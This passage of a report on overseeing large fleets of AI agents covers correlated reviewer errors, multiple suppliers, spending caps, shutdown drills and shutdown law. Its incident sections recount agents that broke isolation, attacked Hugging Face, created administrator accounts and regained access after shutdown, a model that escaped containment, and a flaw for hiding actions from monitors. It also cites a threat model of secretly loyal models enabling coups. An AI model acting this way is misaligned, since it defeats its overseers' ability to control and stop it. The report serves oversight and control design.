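If the proposer's and approver's errors had a correlation of 0.6, the company would pay 310 out of 10,000 forged invoices, compared with 25 if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 1, it would pay 500, the same number as with no approver. At a correlation of 0.6, the approver would miss 62 percent of the forgeries that got past the proposer, compared with 5 percent for an independent approver.

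More copies barely help. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many independent reviewers a panel of *n* correlated reviewers is worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

At a correlation of 0.6, ten reviewers are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.67. Ghanem and Al-Bander explain this with a model from reliability engineering, in which some faults get past every reviewer for the same reason and each reviewer also misses some of the rest by chance. In the invoice example, their model implies that about 3.06 percent of forgeries get past every copy and that each copy misses 2 percent of the rest. Two copies together would miss 3.10 percent, and a hundred would miss 3.06 percent.

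*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses a different model, in which extra checks keep helping, but less than independent checks would. It assumes that half the work is right before checking and that each check catches 70 percent of errors. If the checks were independent, 99.8 percent of the work that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3 percent would be, so about 20 times as many errors get through as an operator who assumed independence would expect.

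People who work separately also make some of the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and everyone tends to get them wrong. Using a different model for each duty can remove errors that come from shared weights, but it won't remove errors on invoices that are hard for any model.

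### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 13 percent and 33 percent.

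Two agents checking an invoice will expose a misread amount if their readings differ, but if both read $1,900 as $9,100, the payment goes through.

After accounting for the models' accuracy, coming from the same company raised the rate of shared wrong answers by only 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them, so an organisation that buys the best model from each of two developers may get less variety than it expects. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

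More recent studies report correlations, which fit the formula more directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models with published weights were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. That study also compared two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24.

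The table applies these correlations to two reviewers who each miss 5 percent of forged invoices.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Chance that both miss a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Least correlated pair in *Nine Judges* | 0.16 | 1.0% |
| Average pair of different models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.24 | 1.4% |
| Two training runs of one model in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.36 to 0.39 | 2.0 to 2.1% |
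| Average pair in *Nine Judges* | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Most correlated pair in *Nine Judges* | 0.60 | 3.1% |
| Always miss the same forgeries | 1 | 5% |

On these figures, replacing a near-copy with a different model reduces the share of forgeries that both reviewers miss from roughly 2 percent to 1.4 percent, or by about a third. That reduction is useful, but 1.4 percent is still more than five times the rate for independent reviewers. Choosing the pair carefully helps more, since the least correlated pair in *Nine Judges* would miss a third as many forgeries as the most correlated one. Replacing an exact copy could reduce misses by more than a third, because the two Qwen versions had slightly different weights. None of these studies used invoices, and the correlation may change when errors are rarer.

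*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher figure. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. But forecasting exaggerates how much the models' flaws overlap, because if three forecasters all sensibly give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, all three have the same large error without sharing any flaw. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often two models would approve the same forged invoice.

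How the organisation combines the reviewers' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. If the organisation holds a payment whenever any reviewer objects, one correct reviewer can stop a bad payment that a majority vote would have approved.

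The drawback is that the models raise many objections. In *Nine Judges*, all nine models were right on 29 percent of items, all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent, and they split on the other 66 percent. A rule requiring all nine to agree would have sent about two thirds of the items to a person.

### Giving reviewers separate evidence

Different models still fail together if they rely on the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) calculates how often a group of three reviewers would approve an unsafe task if at least two of them had to approve it. Without a shared fault, the group approved at most 1.3 percent of unsafe tasks. When all three relied on the same faulty source, tool or calculation, the group approved between 82 and 99.6 percent, depending on the kind of fault.

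If someone changes a supplier's bank details in the company's database to match a forged invoice, every agent that checks the invoice against the database will find that the details match. The approving agent should therefore get the details from another source, such as the signed contract. It should also reach its own view before seeing the proposing agent's explanation, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could lead it to the same mistake.

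Auditing needs the same care. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how many components it shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit scores 0 if its only evidence is the paying agent's own account of its actions, even if the auditor runs on another developer's model and reports to an outside body.

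Ordinary software can do some checks without a model, such as comparing an invoice with the purchase order and delivery record and blocking payment if the amounts differ. It won't share a language model's blind spots, though it can check only what someone wrote a rule for. A person can also repeat the most important checks, but may stop looking closely when there are too many. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of requests for permission. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but at that rate an approval is weak evidence that anyone considered the request.

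An organisation can measure the correlation between its own reviewers by giving them invoices with known faults. Suppose it plants 1,000 forgeries, each agent misses 50, and both miss the same 31. Rearranging the formula gives

r = (0.031 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0475 = 0.6.

With only 100 forgeries, it would expect about three that both reviewers miss, too few for a reliable estimate. Until it has enough data, it can follow the rule in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) and treat reviewers from the same model family as highly correlated, with a correlation of up to 1, so that the second copy's approval adds little or no evidence.

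### Proposals to use more than one supplier

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale if one company's model runs in every ministry and military unit. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that armed forces use AI systems from several independent developers to design and build military AI. The report concerns future systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack. The main danger it describes is *secret loyalties*, where someone trains a model to serve one person or small group while it appears to obey the law. If the whole military depended on one developer whose model had such a loyalty, every copy could turn against the government at once.

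Forethought gives two further reasons for having several suppliers. A security flaw in a sole supplier's model would affect every system that used it, and models from rival developers could monitor each other in sensitive settings. This monitoring works only if the rivals have similar capabilities, because if one developer were far ahead, the others' models might not detect what its model was doing.

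Using models from several suppliers protects better against sabotage than against honest mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same errors. But if one company's chief executive planted a loyalty in its model, a rival's model would normally not share it, unless the rival had trained its model on the compromised model's outputs or used the compromised model to write its training code.

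Buying from several suppliers protects a government only if their systems have to check each other. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 1 percent chance of delivering a compromised model, independently of the other. If either model can launch an operation alone, the chance that a compromised model can do so is about 2 percent, twice the risk with a single supplier. If both must agree, misuse would require both to be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.01 percent.

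Forethought also wants to divide human control of AI. It argues that no individual should command enough military AI systems to stage a coup, which would in effect cap the total AI force under each commander. Inside AI companies, it wants different teams to control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work, and several people to review the code.

Forethought acknowledges that strict rules and divided teams could make AI projects less productive, and that leaders could use this to argue for removing them. It also accepts that concentrating development in a single national project could reduce racing between companies, pay for more safety work and make it harder for foreign spies to steal model weights, but it advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

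A government may also have few suppliers to choose from. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that a handful of companies dominate the industry, including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and that armed forces increasingly depend on them. If two of these companies must approve every operation, an outage or a contract dispute at either one can stop the operation, so the government needs a third supplier or trained people ready to take over.

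## Stopping every copy when a limit is breached

An organisation has to decide in advance what happens when its agents' total reaches the cap. If a ledger reserves money before each action, it can refuse the next one. But if the total has gone past the cap, some actions must have bypassed the ledger or been given the wrong price. Refusing requests through the ledger may then not stop every action, so someone has to cut off the agents themselves.

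### Five possible responses

The speeds in this table assume that the organisation built the controls before it needed them.

| Response | Who decides | How fast it acts | What it breaks for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents down | Software, at a level set in advance | Seconds | Urgent jobs miss their deadlines |
| Refuse further actions | Software | Before the next action | Jobs stop half done |
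| Grant a recorded exception | A named person who did not ask for it | Minutes to hours | Requests wait in a queue |
| Suspend one class of work | The responder on duty | Minutes | Everyone who relies on that class, including people whose agents did nothing wrong |
| Stop the model everywhere | The developer's leaders, or a responder they have authorised in advance | Minutes at best | Every product and customer that uses the model |

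Slowing the agents down gives people time to investigate, but at any fixed speed the fleet still reaches the cap. With $50,000 left, a fleet spending $10,000 a minute reaches it in five minutes, or in 50 minutes at a tenth of that speed. The organisation can instead limit spending each minute to a percentage of the remaining budget. If the limit is 1 percent and the fleet always spends the maximum, it spends $500 in the first minute and has about $27,000 left after an hour. The fleet never quite reaches the cap, but the permitted amounts soon become too small for an ordinary order.

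A refusal in the middle of a job can itself do damage. An agent that has booked a venue but can't pay the caterer has committed the company to an event it can't hold. To avoid this, the agent can reserve the cost of the whole job before starting. The ledger should also keep accepting cancellations and refunds after the cap is reached, because they reduce the amount at risk.

The record of an exception should state the action, the amount, the reason, who asked, who approved and when the approval expires. The approver can't be the person who asked, or an agent running on the same model as the agent that would act. If nobody answers, the refusal stands. Exceptions also need their own limit, as in the simulated purchasing fleet.

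People can handle only a few exceptions at a time. Someone who spends three minutes on each request can decide 20 an hour, so if a price alert leads 50 agents to ask at once, the last one waits two and a half hours. An approver with a queue that long is likely to stop reading the requests. If the same team needs exceptions every week, its managers should either raise the cap openly or cut the work. After a breach, nobody should grant exceptions until someone has found out how the agents got past the ledger, because before then nobody knows what an approval would let through.

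A company can suspend one class of work and keep the rest of the fleet running. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August 2026 on its latest models intended for deployment. It then resumed some smaller training runs and evaluations but kept its largest planned run on hold. A company can do the same with its agents only if it knows which agents do which work. If its register doesn't show which agents make payments, it has to stop all of them or cancel the payment credential they share.

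### The July 2026 incident as a test of stopping

OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in which agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they joined steadily as the attack went on, so an earlier stop would probably have left fewer agents involved.

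OpenAI had chances to stop earlier. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert led responders to a run of the same test in which agents were already communicating without permission. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service and took the service offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that started its response, and the next day it connected its agents to the attack.

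The shutdown took nine days. On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the active runs of the test and then blocked the test from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models behind most of the attack, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) from the same family.

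The entries for 23 and 25 July suggest that some related work continued after the first shutdown. The checkpoint found on 29 July is clearer evidence that a company can declare a model family stopped and still miss a copy. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as low-traffic, so a search for busy machines would tend to miss it. With a register of every checkpoint and derivative, including idle ones, responders could check whether the shutdown had missed any.

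Ending the instances was also not enough. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. A stop therefore has to cancel any access that agents have obtained or created for themselves, as well as the credentials the organisation gave them.

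This case was easy in one respect, because the research model was an internal prototype and no customer lost a service when OpenAI shut it down. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the attack, running with reduced safeguards. But the shutdowns of 23 to 29 July concerned the research model's family, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products. The nine days therefore measure how long a stop took when nobody outside the company depended on the model.

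### Halting work by type

In the same report, OpenAI said it was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, selecting them by type of work, type of agent or evaluation task. A responder could then stop every cybersecurity test, or every agent of one kind, without tracking down each run. As OpenAI describes them, these tools cover evaluations but not the agents its customers run.

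OpenAI also changed the rule for deciding whether to stop a run. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people paged did not respond.

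The 30-minute rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. Whether that is worth it depends on the cost of a pause, *C*, the loss that a pause would prevent, *H*, and the probability *p* that the alert is real. Pausing is the better choice when

p × H > C.

If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a $5 million loss, the responder should pause whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1 percent. Few responders could establish in half an hour that the chance is lower than that. The case for pausing is weaker if alerts are so frequent that the fleet is always paused, and responders who expect every alert to be false may stop investigating them. The remedy is to make alerts more accurate and pauses cheaper, for example by pausing only one class of work.

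OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own reconstruction after the fact, and it covers only the alert, after which a person or software still has to stop the agents.

### The September 2026 pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment contacted a chatbot outside it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

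OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and all tool use for its most capable models, which amounted to stopping its most capable internal agents. As worded, the pause still allowed those models to produce text without tools.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. The model that escaped was not to resume training, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned a new training run in its place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents such pauses as part of how the company now paces its work.

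Before it resumed training, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape, and it fixed the flaws they found. But a stop that depends on an alert fails if the monitoring misses the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in 2026 found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

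One protection against a failed shutdown command is a *lease*, a permission that expires unless the organisation renews it. If each agent's credentials last five minutes, the operator can stop the fleet by not renewing them, even if no command reaches the agents. The fleet also stops if the control system breaks. However, an ordinary fault in the renewal system interrupts everyone's work, and a lease does not affect access that an agent has obtained elsewhere.

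The operator should first block new starts and cancel credentials, then end the running instances, and finally lock the weights so that nobody can start the model again from a forgotten script. If the operator ends all 10,000 of the 30-second instances in the earlier example but not the system that launches them, the fleet is back at full size within 30 seconds.

### California's attempt to require a shutdown

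Nothing required OpenAI to be able to stop within a certain time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million.

The bill defined a *full shutdown* as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself if the developer controls it, and all derivatives the developer controls. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so a full shutdown would probably have had to include a forgotten checkpoint of a covered model, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July.

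The duty covered only what was "controlled by a developer", so a developer would have had to be able to stop the instances on its own servers, including those serving customers, but not copies that others had downloaded or stolen. If another company fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, the result would have been a new covered model. That company would have counted as its developer and would have had to be able to shut it down.

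The bill left much of the decision to the developer. It set no deadline beyond "promptly", and each developer would have described its own conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol. Developers would also have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. That concern is legitimate if a power company or hospital network depends on the model, but it would also make the most widely used models the hardest to stop. A developer could reduce the disruption by requiring such customers to keep a fallback that doesn't run on the same model family.

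Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. His point about size applies to aggregate caps, because 10,000 copies of a cheap model with payment credentials can spend as much as 10,000 copies of an expensive one.

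In 2025 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, proposed a narrower bill, SB 53, which relied mainly on transparency. He agreed to add a disclosure about shutdown, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Large developers would have had to state in their published safety protocols whether they could fully shut down a model after a critical incident, though they would not have needed that ability. The disclosure applied only to developers that kept control of their models, since nobody can shut down every copy of a model with open weights. Customers and insurers would have learned which developers claimed they could shut down a model, but developers would not have had to show that the shutdown worked.

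Amendments narrowed the bill, and the enacted law does not include this disclosure requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the 5 September version, which Newsom signed later that month, lists ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must address. Shutdown is not among them, and the closest is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A large developer in California therefore has to publish how it handles such incidents, but not whether it could stop every copy it controls.

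### A stop drill

An organisation can test its own stop by running a drill. The drill needs someone outside the response team to prepare it, and a set of harmless test agents that write the time to a separate log every second.

1. The organiser starts the test agents in places where real ones run. Some should be easy to miss, such as a sub-agent, a fine-tuned version of the model, a checkpoint with little traffic and an agent in another team's cloud account.
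2. The organiser pushes a test ledger past its cap without telling the responders when this will happen.
3. The responder on duty decides what to stop and stops it, without help from the engineers who built the controls.
4. The organiser reads the separate log to find when each test agent last acted. A control panel may show only that someone sent the command.
5. Someone tries to restart the agents, first with the old credentials and then from a saved copy of the weights.
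6. The responders restore the service, with approval from a second person.

Organisations should run at least one drill with the automatic shutdown disabled, because timing only the automatic shutdown doesn't show how long a manual one would take. In September, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop a run by hand.

The time allowed follows from the harm that the cap is meant to prevent. In the symbols used to set the cap (*T* for the smallest harmful total, *u* for uncounted use and *B* for the cap), and with *v* as the fleet's highest spending rate, the whole stop must take less than

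(T − u − B) ÷ v.

For the company that had to avoid losing $6 million, this leaves $6 million − $1 million − $2.5 million = $2.5 million for the agents' spending between the breach and the stop. At $10,000 a minute, the company has 250 minutes to stop them, so a delay like OpenAI's of 20 September, which was at most about 168 minutes, would be short enough. If a price alert pushes spending to $1 million a minute, the company has two and a half minutes. It can't rely on an on-call employee to wake up, understand the problem and act in that time, so it needs an automatic stop or a lower limit on the rate of spending.

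| Measurement | Pass mark | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time from breach to alert, from alert to decision, and from decision to the last action | The sum is within the time allowed | The longest of the three shows where to look |
| Test agents still acting after the stop | None | The register or the shutdown list is incomplete |
| Successful restarts | None | Credentials or weights are still available |
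| Agents stopped outside the chosen class | None | The labels for types of work are wrong |
| Essential services that lost their function | None | The fallback is missing or uses the same model |
| Time to restore the service | Within what users were promised | Nobody has the authority or the checklist to restart |

A perfect result with a few test agents proves little about a large fleet. If the responders stop all 30 test agents, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or 1,000 agents in a fleet of 10,000. With 300 test agents, the bound falls to about 1 percent, or 100 agents. Both figures assume that the test agents are as hard to find as the real ones, so the organiser should hide some of them well.

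Stopping a live service in a drill can hurt the people who depend on it, so the organisation should start with a test fleet, then stop a small share of real work at a quiet hour. It also needs some drills at busy times, when the agents spend fastest and the responders have other problems. Each new model, cloud account or payment system can add agents that the old shutdown list doesn't cover, so the organisation should repeat the drill before giving those agents real authority.

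## Applying one cap across all of a developer's customers

A company can add up the use of its own agents because it runs them all. Applying a cap to a whole model family means adding up use by the agents of thousands of customers who don't know each other. The developer is best placed to keep that total, but it sees only part of what its customers' agents do and can block even less.

### Who can see the use and who can refuse it

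When an agent acts, the model writes a request to use a tool, known as a *tool call*, and a program carries it out. The developer sees the whole action if it runs the tool itself, such as a web search on its own servers, but sees only the request if the customer's software runs the tool.

| Quantity | Who can see it | Who can refuse it | Is a cap across customers enforceable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
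| Tokens and computation | The developer, or the cloud company that runs the model for it | The same | Yes, on servers that the developer or its partners run |
| Calls to the developer's tools | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Calls to the customer's tools | The developer sees the request, and the customer sees the result | Either of them | Partly, because it limits requests and not their effects |
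| Completed actions, such as emails sent | The customer and the platform that delivers them | The same | No, unless customers or platforms report to a shared ledger |
| Money spent | The customer, its bank and the seller | The same | No, because a bank can limit one customer but doesn't know which model ordered a payment |

Counting tool calls is a poor substitute for counting actions. One call can send an email to 5,000 people, so 2,000 calls can produce 10 million messages. The developer could count the recipients listed in each request, but if a request is addressed only to "all subscribers", the number of recipients is in the customer's database. The count can also be too high, because the customer's software may reject a call that the developer has already counted.

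A cap on messages therefore needs the help of whoever delivers them. An email provider could refuse an agent's message unless the developer's ledger showed an allowance reserved for it. But the provider would have to recognise which messages came from agents, and customers could switch to a provider that didn't check. Until then, a developer can cap tokens and the use of its own tools, but those caps limit everything else only loosely.

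### What developers limit today

Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets a separate allowance for each customer organisation. The three standard tiers cap monthly spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000, while larger customers arrange their own limits and have no monthly spending cap. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, with monthly limits of $100 to $200,000 for each organisation. Both companies also limit how fast a customer can use each model. Neither document describes a limit on all customers' combined use.

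These limits have the same weakness as limits on single agents. If 40,000 customers each had a monthly limit of $200,000, together they could spend $8 billion a month. Even a single customer on Anthropic's highest standard tier can generate 2 million tokens a minute with Claude Opus 5.5, which is enough for 14.4 million 200-token messages a day if the customer hasn't reached its monthly spending cap.

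A customer can also send more input by using several versions of a model. Anthropic applies one combined limit to Opus 4.5 through 4.8, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own. On the lowest standard tier, each of these three limits is 2 million input tokens a minute, so a customer that uses all three can send 6 million. Input stored from earlier requests doesn't count toward the limits. If 80 percent of a customer's input is stored text, the customer can send 10 million tokens a minute under a 2 million limit.

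The nearest thing to a cap on total use is hardware capacity. OpenAI returns an error when a model is temporarily overloaded, so heavy use by some customers can block others. But this limit rises whenever the company adds servers, and it isn't based on any particular harm. OpenAI also advises customers that send more than 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. A customer can still increase its traffic fivefold in an hour at that rate, and thousands of customers can do this at once.

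### What the developer cannot count

A developer that sells one model through several cloud companies may still be able to count customers' use itself. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS pay through Amazon, but Anthropic manages their rate limits directly, according to AWS's *Rate limits*, so it could include them in a total. If a cloud company runs the model itself and sets its own quotas, the developer depends on that company's count. If three cloud companies each enforced the full cap of 10 million messages, their customers could send 30 million in total. The developer can instead divide the cap among the companies, for example into shares of 6 million, 3 million and 1 million, without learning who their customers are.

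Some customers build the model into a product with thousands of users. OpenAI advises these customers to limit each user's usage and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit. It also advises them to consider allowing automated social media posting only for customers they trust. These measures are only advice. OpenAI's own limits apply to the customer's organisation and projects, not to individual users.

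A developer whose contracts forbid it to keep prompts and answers can still keep a running total of tool calls, adding each one as it happens and then discarding the text. But it can't correct the total later. If its software counted calendar entries as outbound messages for a week, the developer would have no record from which to work out the true number.

Use is harder to count when the model runs on the customer's own servers, because the model may have no connection to the developer. The developer could supply software that stops after a fixed amount of use, such as 300,000 messages over 30 days, and count the full amount against the cap in advance. This works only if the customer can't alter the software or copy the weights. Computation is easier to cap with encrypted processing in the cloud, because the cloud operator knows how many chips are running and for how long, even if it can't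 read the data.

A customer can also open many accounts, as in a Sybil attack. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits and raises the limits as they build a history, partly to prevent fraud. At OpenAI, an account that has paid $5 has a monthly limit of $100, while one that has paid $1,000 has a limit of $200,000. Reaching $200,000 with $5 accounts would take 2,000 of them and $10,000 in payments, so a single account is less expensive up to that limit. But a customer who wants more could open ten accounts, pay $1,000 on each, and spend a total of $2 million a month. The developer could look for a shared owner by comparing payment cards and company registration numbers.

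### Dividing 10 million messages among 40,000 customers

Suppose a developer has solved the counting problem and caps its customers' agents at a combined 10 million outbound messages a day. It has 40,000 customers and guarantees each 100 messages, or 4 million in total. The remaining 6 million form a shared pool for customers that need more.

On an ordinary day, 300 large customers, such as hospital groups sending appointment reminders, send 15,000 messages each. The other 39,700 customers send 50 each. The large customers take 4.47 million messages from the pool, and all customers together send about 6.5 million.

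An attacker takes over a small customer's account and, starting at midnight, sends 100,000 messages a minute. If the pool is first come, first served, it is empty by 1 a.m. Total usage stays within the cap and the small customers notice nothing, but each hospital group can send only 100 reminders that day instead of 15,000.

The developer can prevent this by changing how it shares the pool. The table shows how many messages each hospital group could send under four rules when an attacker has either one or 1,000 of the 40,000 accounts.

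| Rule for the pool | Attacker with one account | Attacker with 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 100 | 100 |
| No account may take more than 1 percent (60,000) | 15,000 | 100 |
| Equal shares for everyone who asks, up to what they need | 15,000 | 4,715 |
| No verified owner may take more than 1 percent | 15,000 | 15,000 |

A per-account limit fails against the larger attack because 100 accounts are enough to use up the pool. Equal shares split 6 million messages among the 1,000 attacking accounts and the 300 hospital groups, giving each about 4,615. Each hospital group also gets its guaranteed 100 messages.

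Equal sharing also requires the developer to know the whole day's demand at midnight, before the hospitals have sent any requests. The developer could instead release 250,000 messages an hour and share them among the customers who want them at the time. But if no other customer wanted messages overnight, an attacker could take 2 million by 8 a.m., leaving 4 million for hospital groups that need 4.47 million.

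The limit per verified owner protects the hospital groups best in this example, as long as the developer can tell that the 1,000 accounts have one owner. It can't replace the cap on the total, because the 40,000 limits add up to 2.4 billion messages. Similarly, Anthropic allows the limits for teams within one organisation to add up to more than the organisation's limit, but the organisation's limit still applies.

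The guarantee should also apply to each verified owner rather than each account, or someone could multiply it by opening more accounts. It has to shrink as the developer gains customers, since 100,000 customers with guarantees of 100 messages each would use up the whole cap. Current contracts may offer no such guarantee. Anthropic, for example, describes its limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums".

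None of these rules can separate useful messages from harmful ones if the fault is in the model itself. If a faulty update led each customer's agents to attempt 1,000 messages, they would attempt 40 million in total. The cap would stop 30 million of them, but with equal shares each customer would still send 250, so the developer would have to stop the model.

### Three precedents from finance

Financial regulators have long had to deal with people who spread their activity over many accounts. The three rules described here add up the accounts of one person or company. A model-family cap would limit the total across unrelated parties, which none of these rules does. A fishing quota is closer, because it sets a total catch and divides it among boats.

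#### Position limits

A US position limit is the largest number of futures contracts (agreements to trade something later at a set price) that one trader may hold for speculation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rule *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) requires traders to count the contracts in all accounts whose trading they control, or in which they own at least 10 percent, toward one limit, so that they can't hold the maximum in each account. People who act under an agreement, even an implied one, count as a single trader. Someone who controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must also combine those, even if an exemption would otherwise apply.

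A trader doesn't have to count the positions of a company it partly owns toward its own limit if the two trade independently. They must not know each other's trading decisions, share the staff who make them or use the same trading system. A developer shouldn't make the same exception for separately managed subsidiaries, because they can still run the same faulty model.

The CFTC has barely enforced the rule on adding up accounts. Its staff have suspended parts of the rule since it took effect in 2017, after the industry questioned whether compliance was commercially practical. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) explains that, until a new rule takes effect, staff will not recommend action over identical strategies unless someone is wilfully evading the limits. Traders don't submit the reports the rule describes, according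 to the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026). In 2016 the CFTC estimated that claiming exemptions would cost 240 firms a total of only about $1.1 million a year.

In August 2024, the regulator penalised a trader for exceeding a limit across several exchanges for the first time (CFTC, 2024). The oil trader Vitol held options on two exchanges equivalent to 7,484 crude oil contracts on 17 May 2022, when the limit was 6,000. It was fined $500,000 for this and other breaches 27 months later. A penalty that late may still deter traders, but it can't stop AI agents while they are sending messages.

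Limits also fail when one marketplace lacks data on positions held in another. In 2006 the NYMEX exchange ordered the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its natural gas positions. Amaranth moved them to ICE, a rival exchange that did not restrict their size, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coleman Report On Excessive Speculation*. A subcommittee hearing chart was titled "NYMEX Could Not See Amaranth's ICE Positions". A customer could similarly get around a cap by using two clouds that sell the same model, unless the developer divides the cap between the clouds.

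Even a bank with large compliance teams can add up accounts incorrectly for years. Steptoe's *CFTC Settles First Compliance-Related Charges with Swap Dealers* describes an allegation that Citi submitted inaccurate reports on large traders for about seven years. A programming error in 2015 reportedly affected accounts under common control or ownership. A developer could test for such errors by opening several accounts under one owner and checking that the ledger combines them.

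Position limits are a weak analogy for caps on AI agents for two reasons. Regulators can count futures contracts because they are standard units, and can order a trader to sell them because the trader may hold them for days. But agents' actions vary widely, and many are irreversible. Regulators also combine traders' positions based on common ownership or control, which unrelated customers of one faulty model don't have.

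#### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers who trade on stock exchanges or give customers access to them. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that block orders that would exceed a customer's total credit limit, which the broker sets in advance. These controls check an order before it reaches the market, much as a ledger reserves money before an agent acts.

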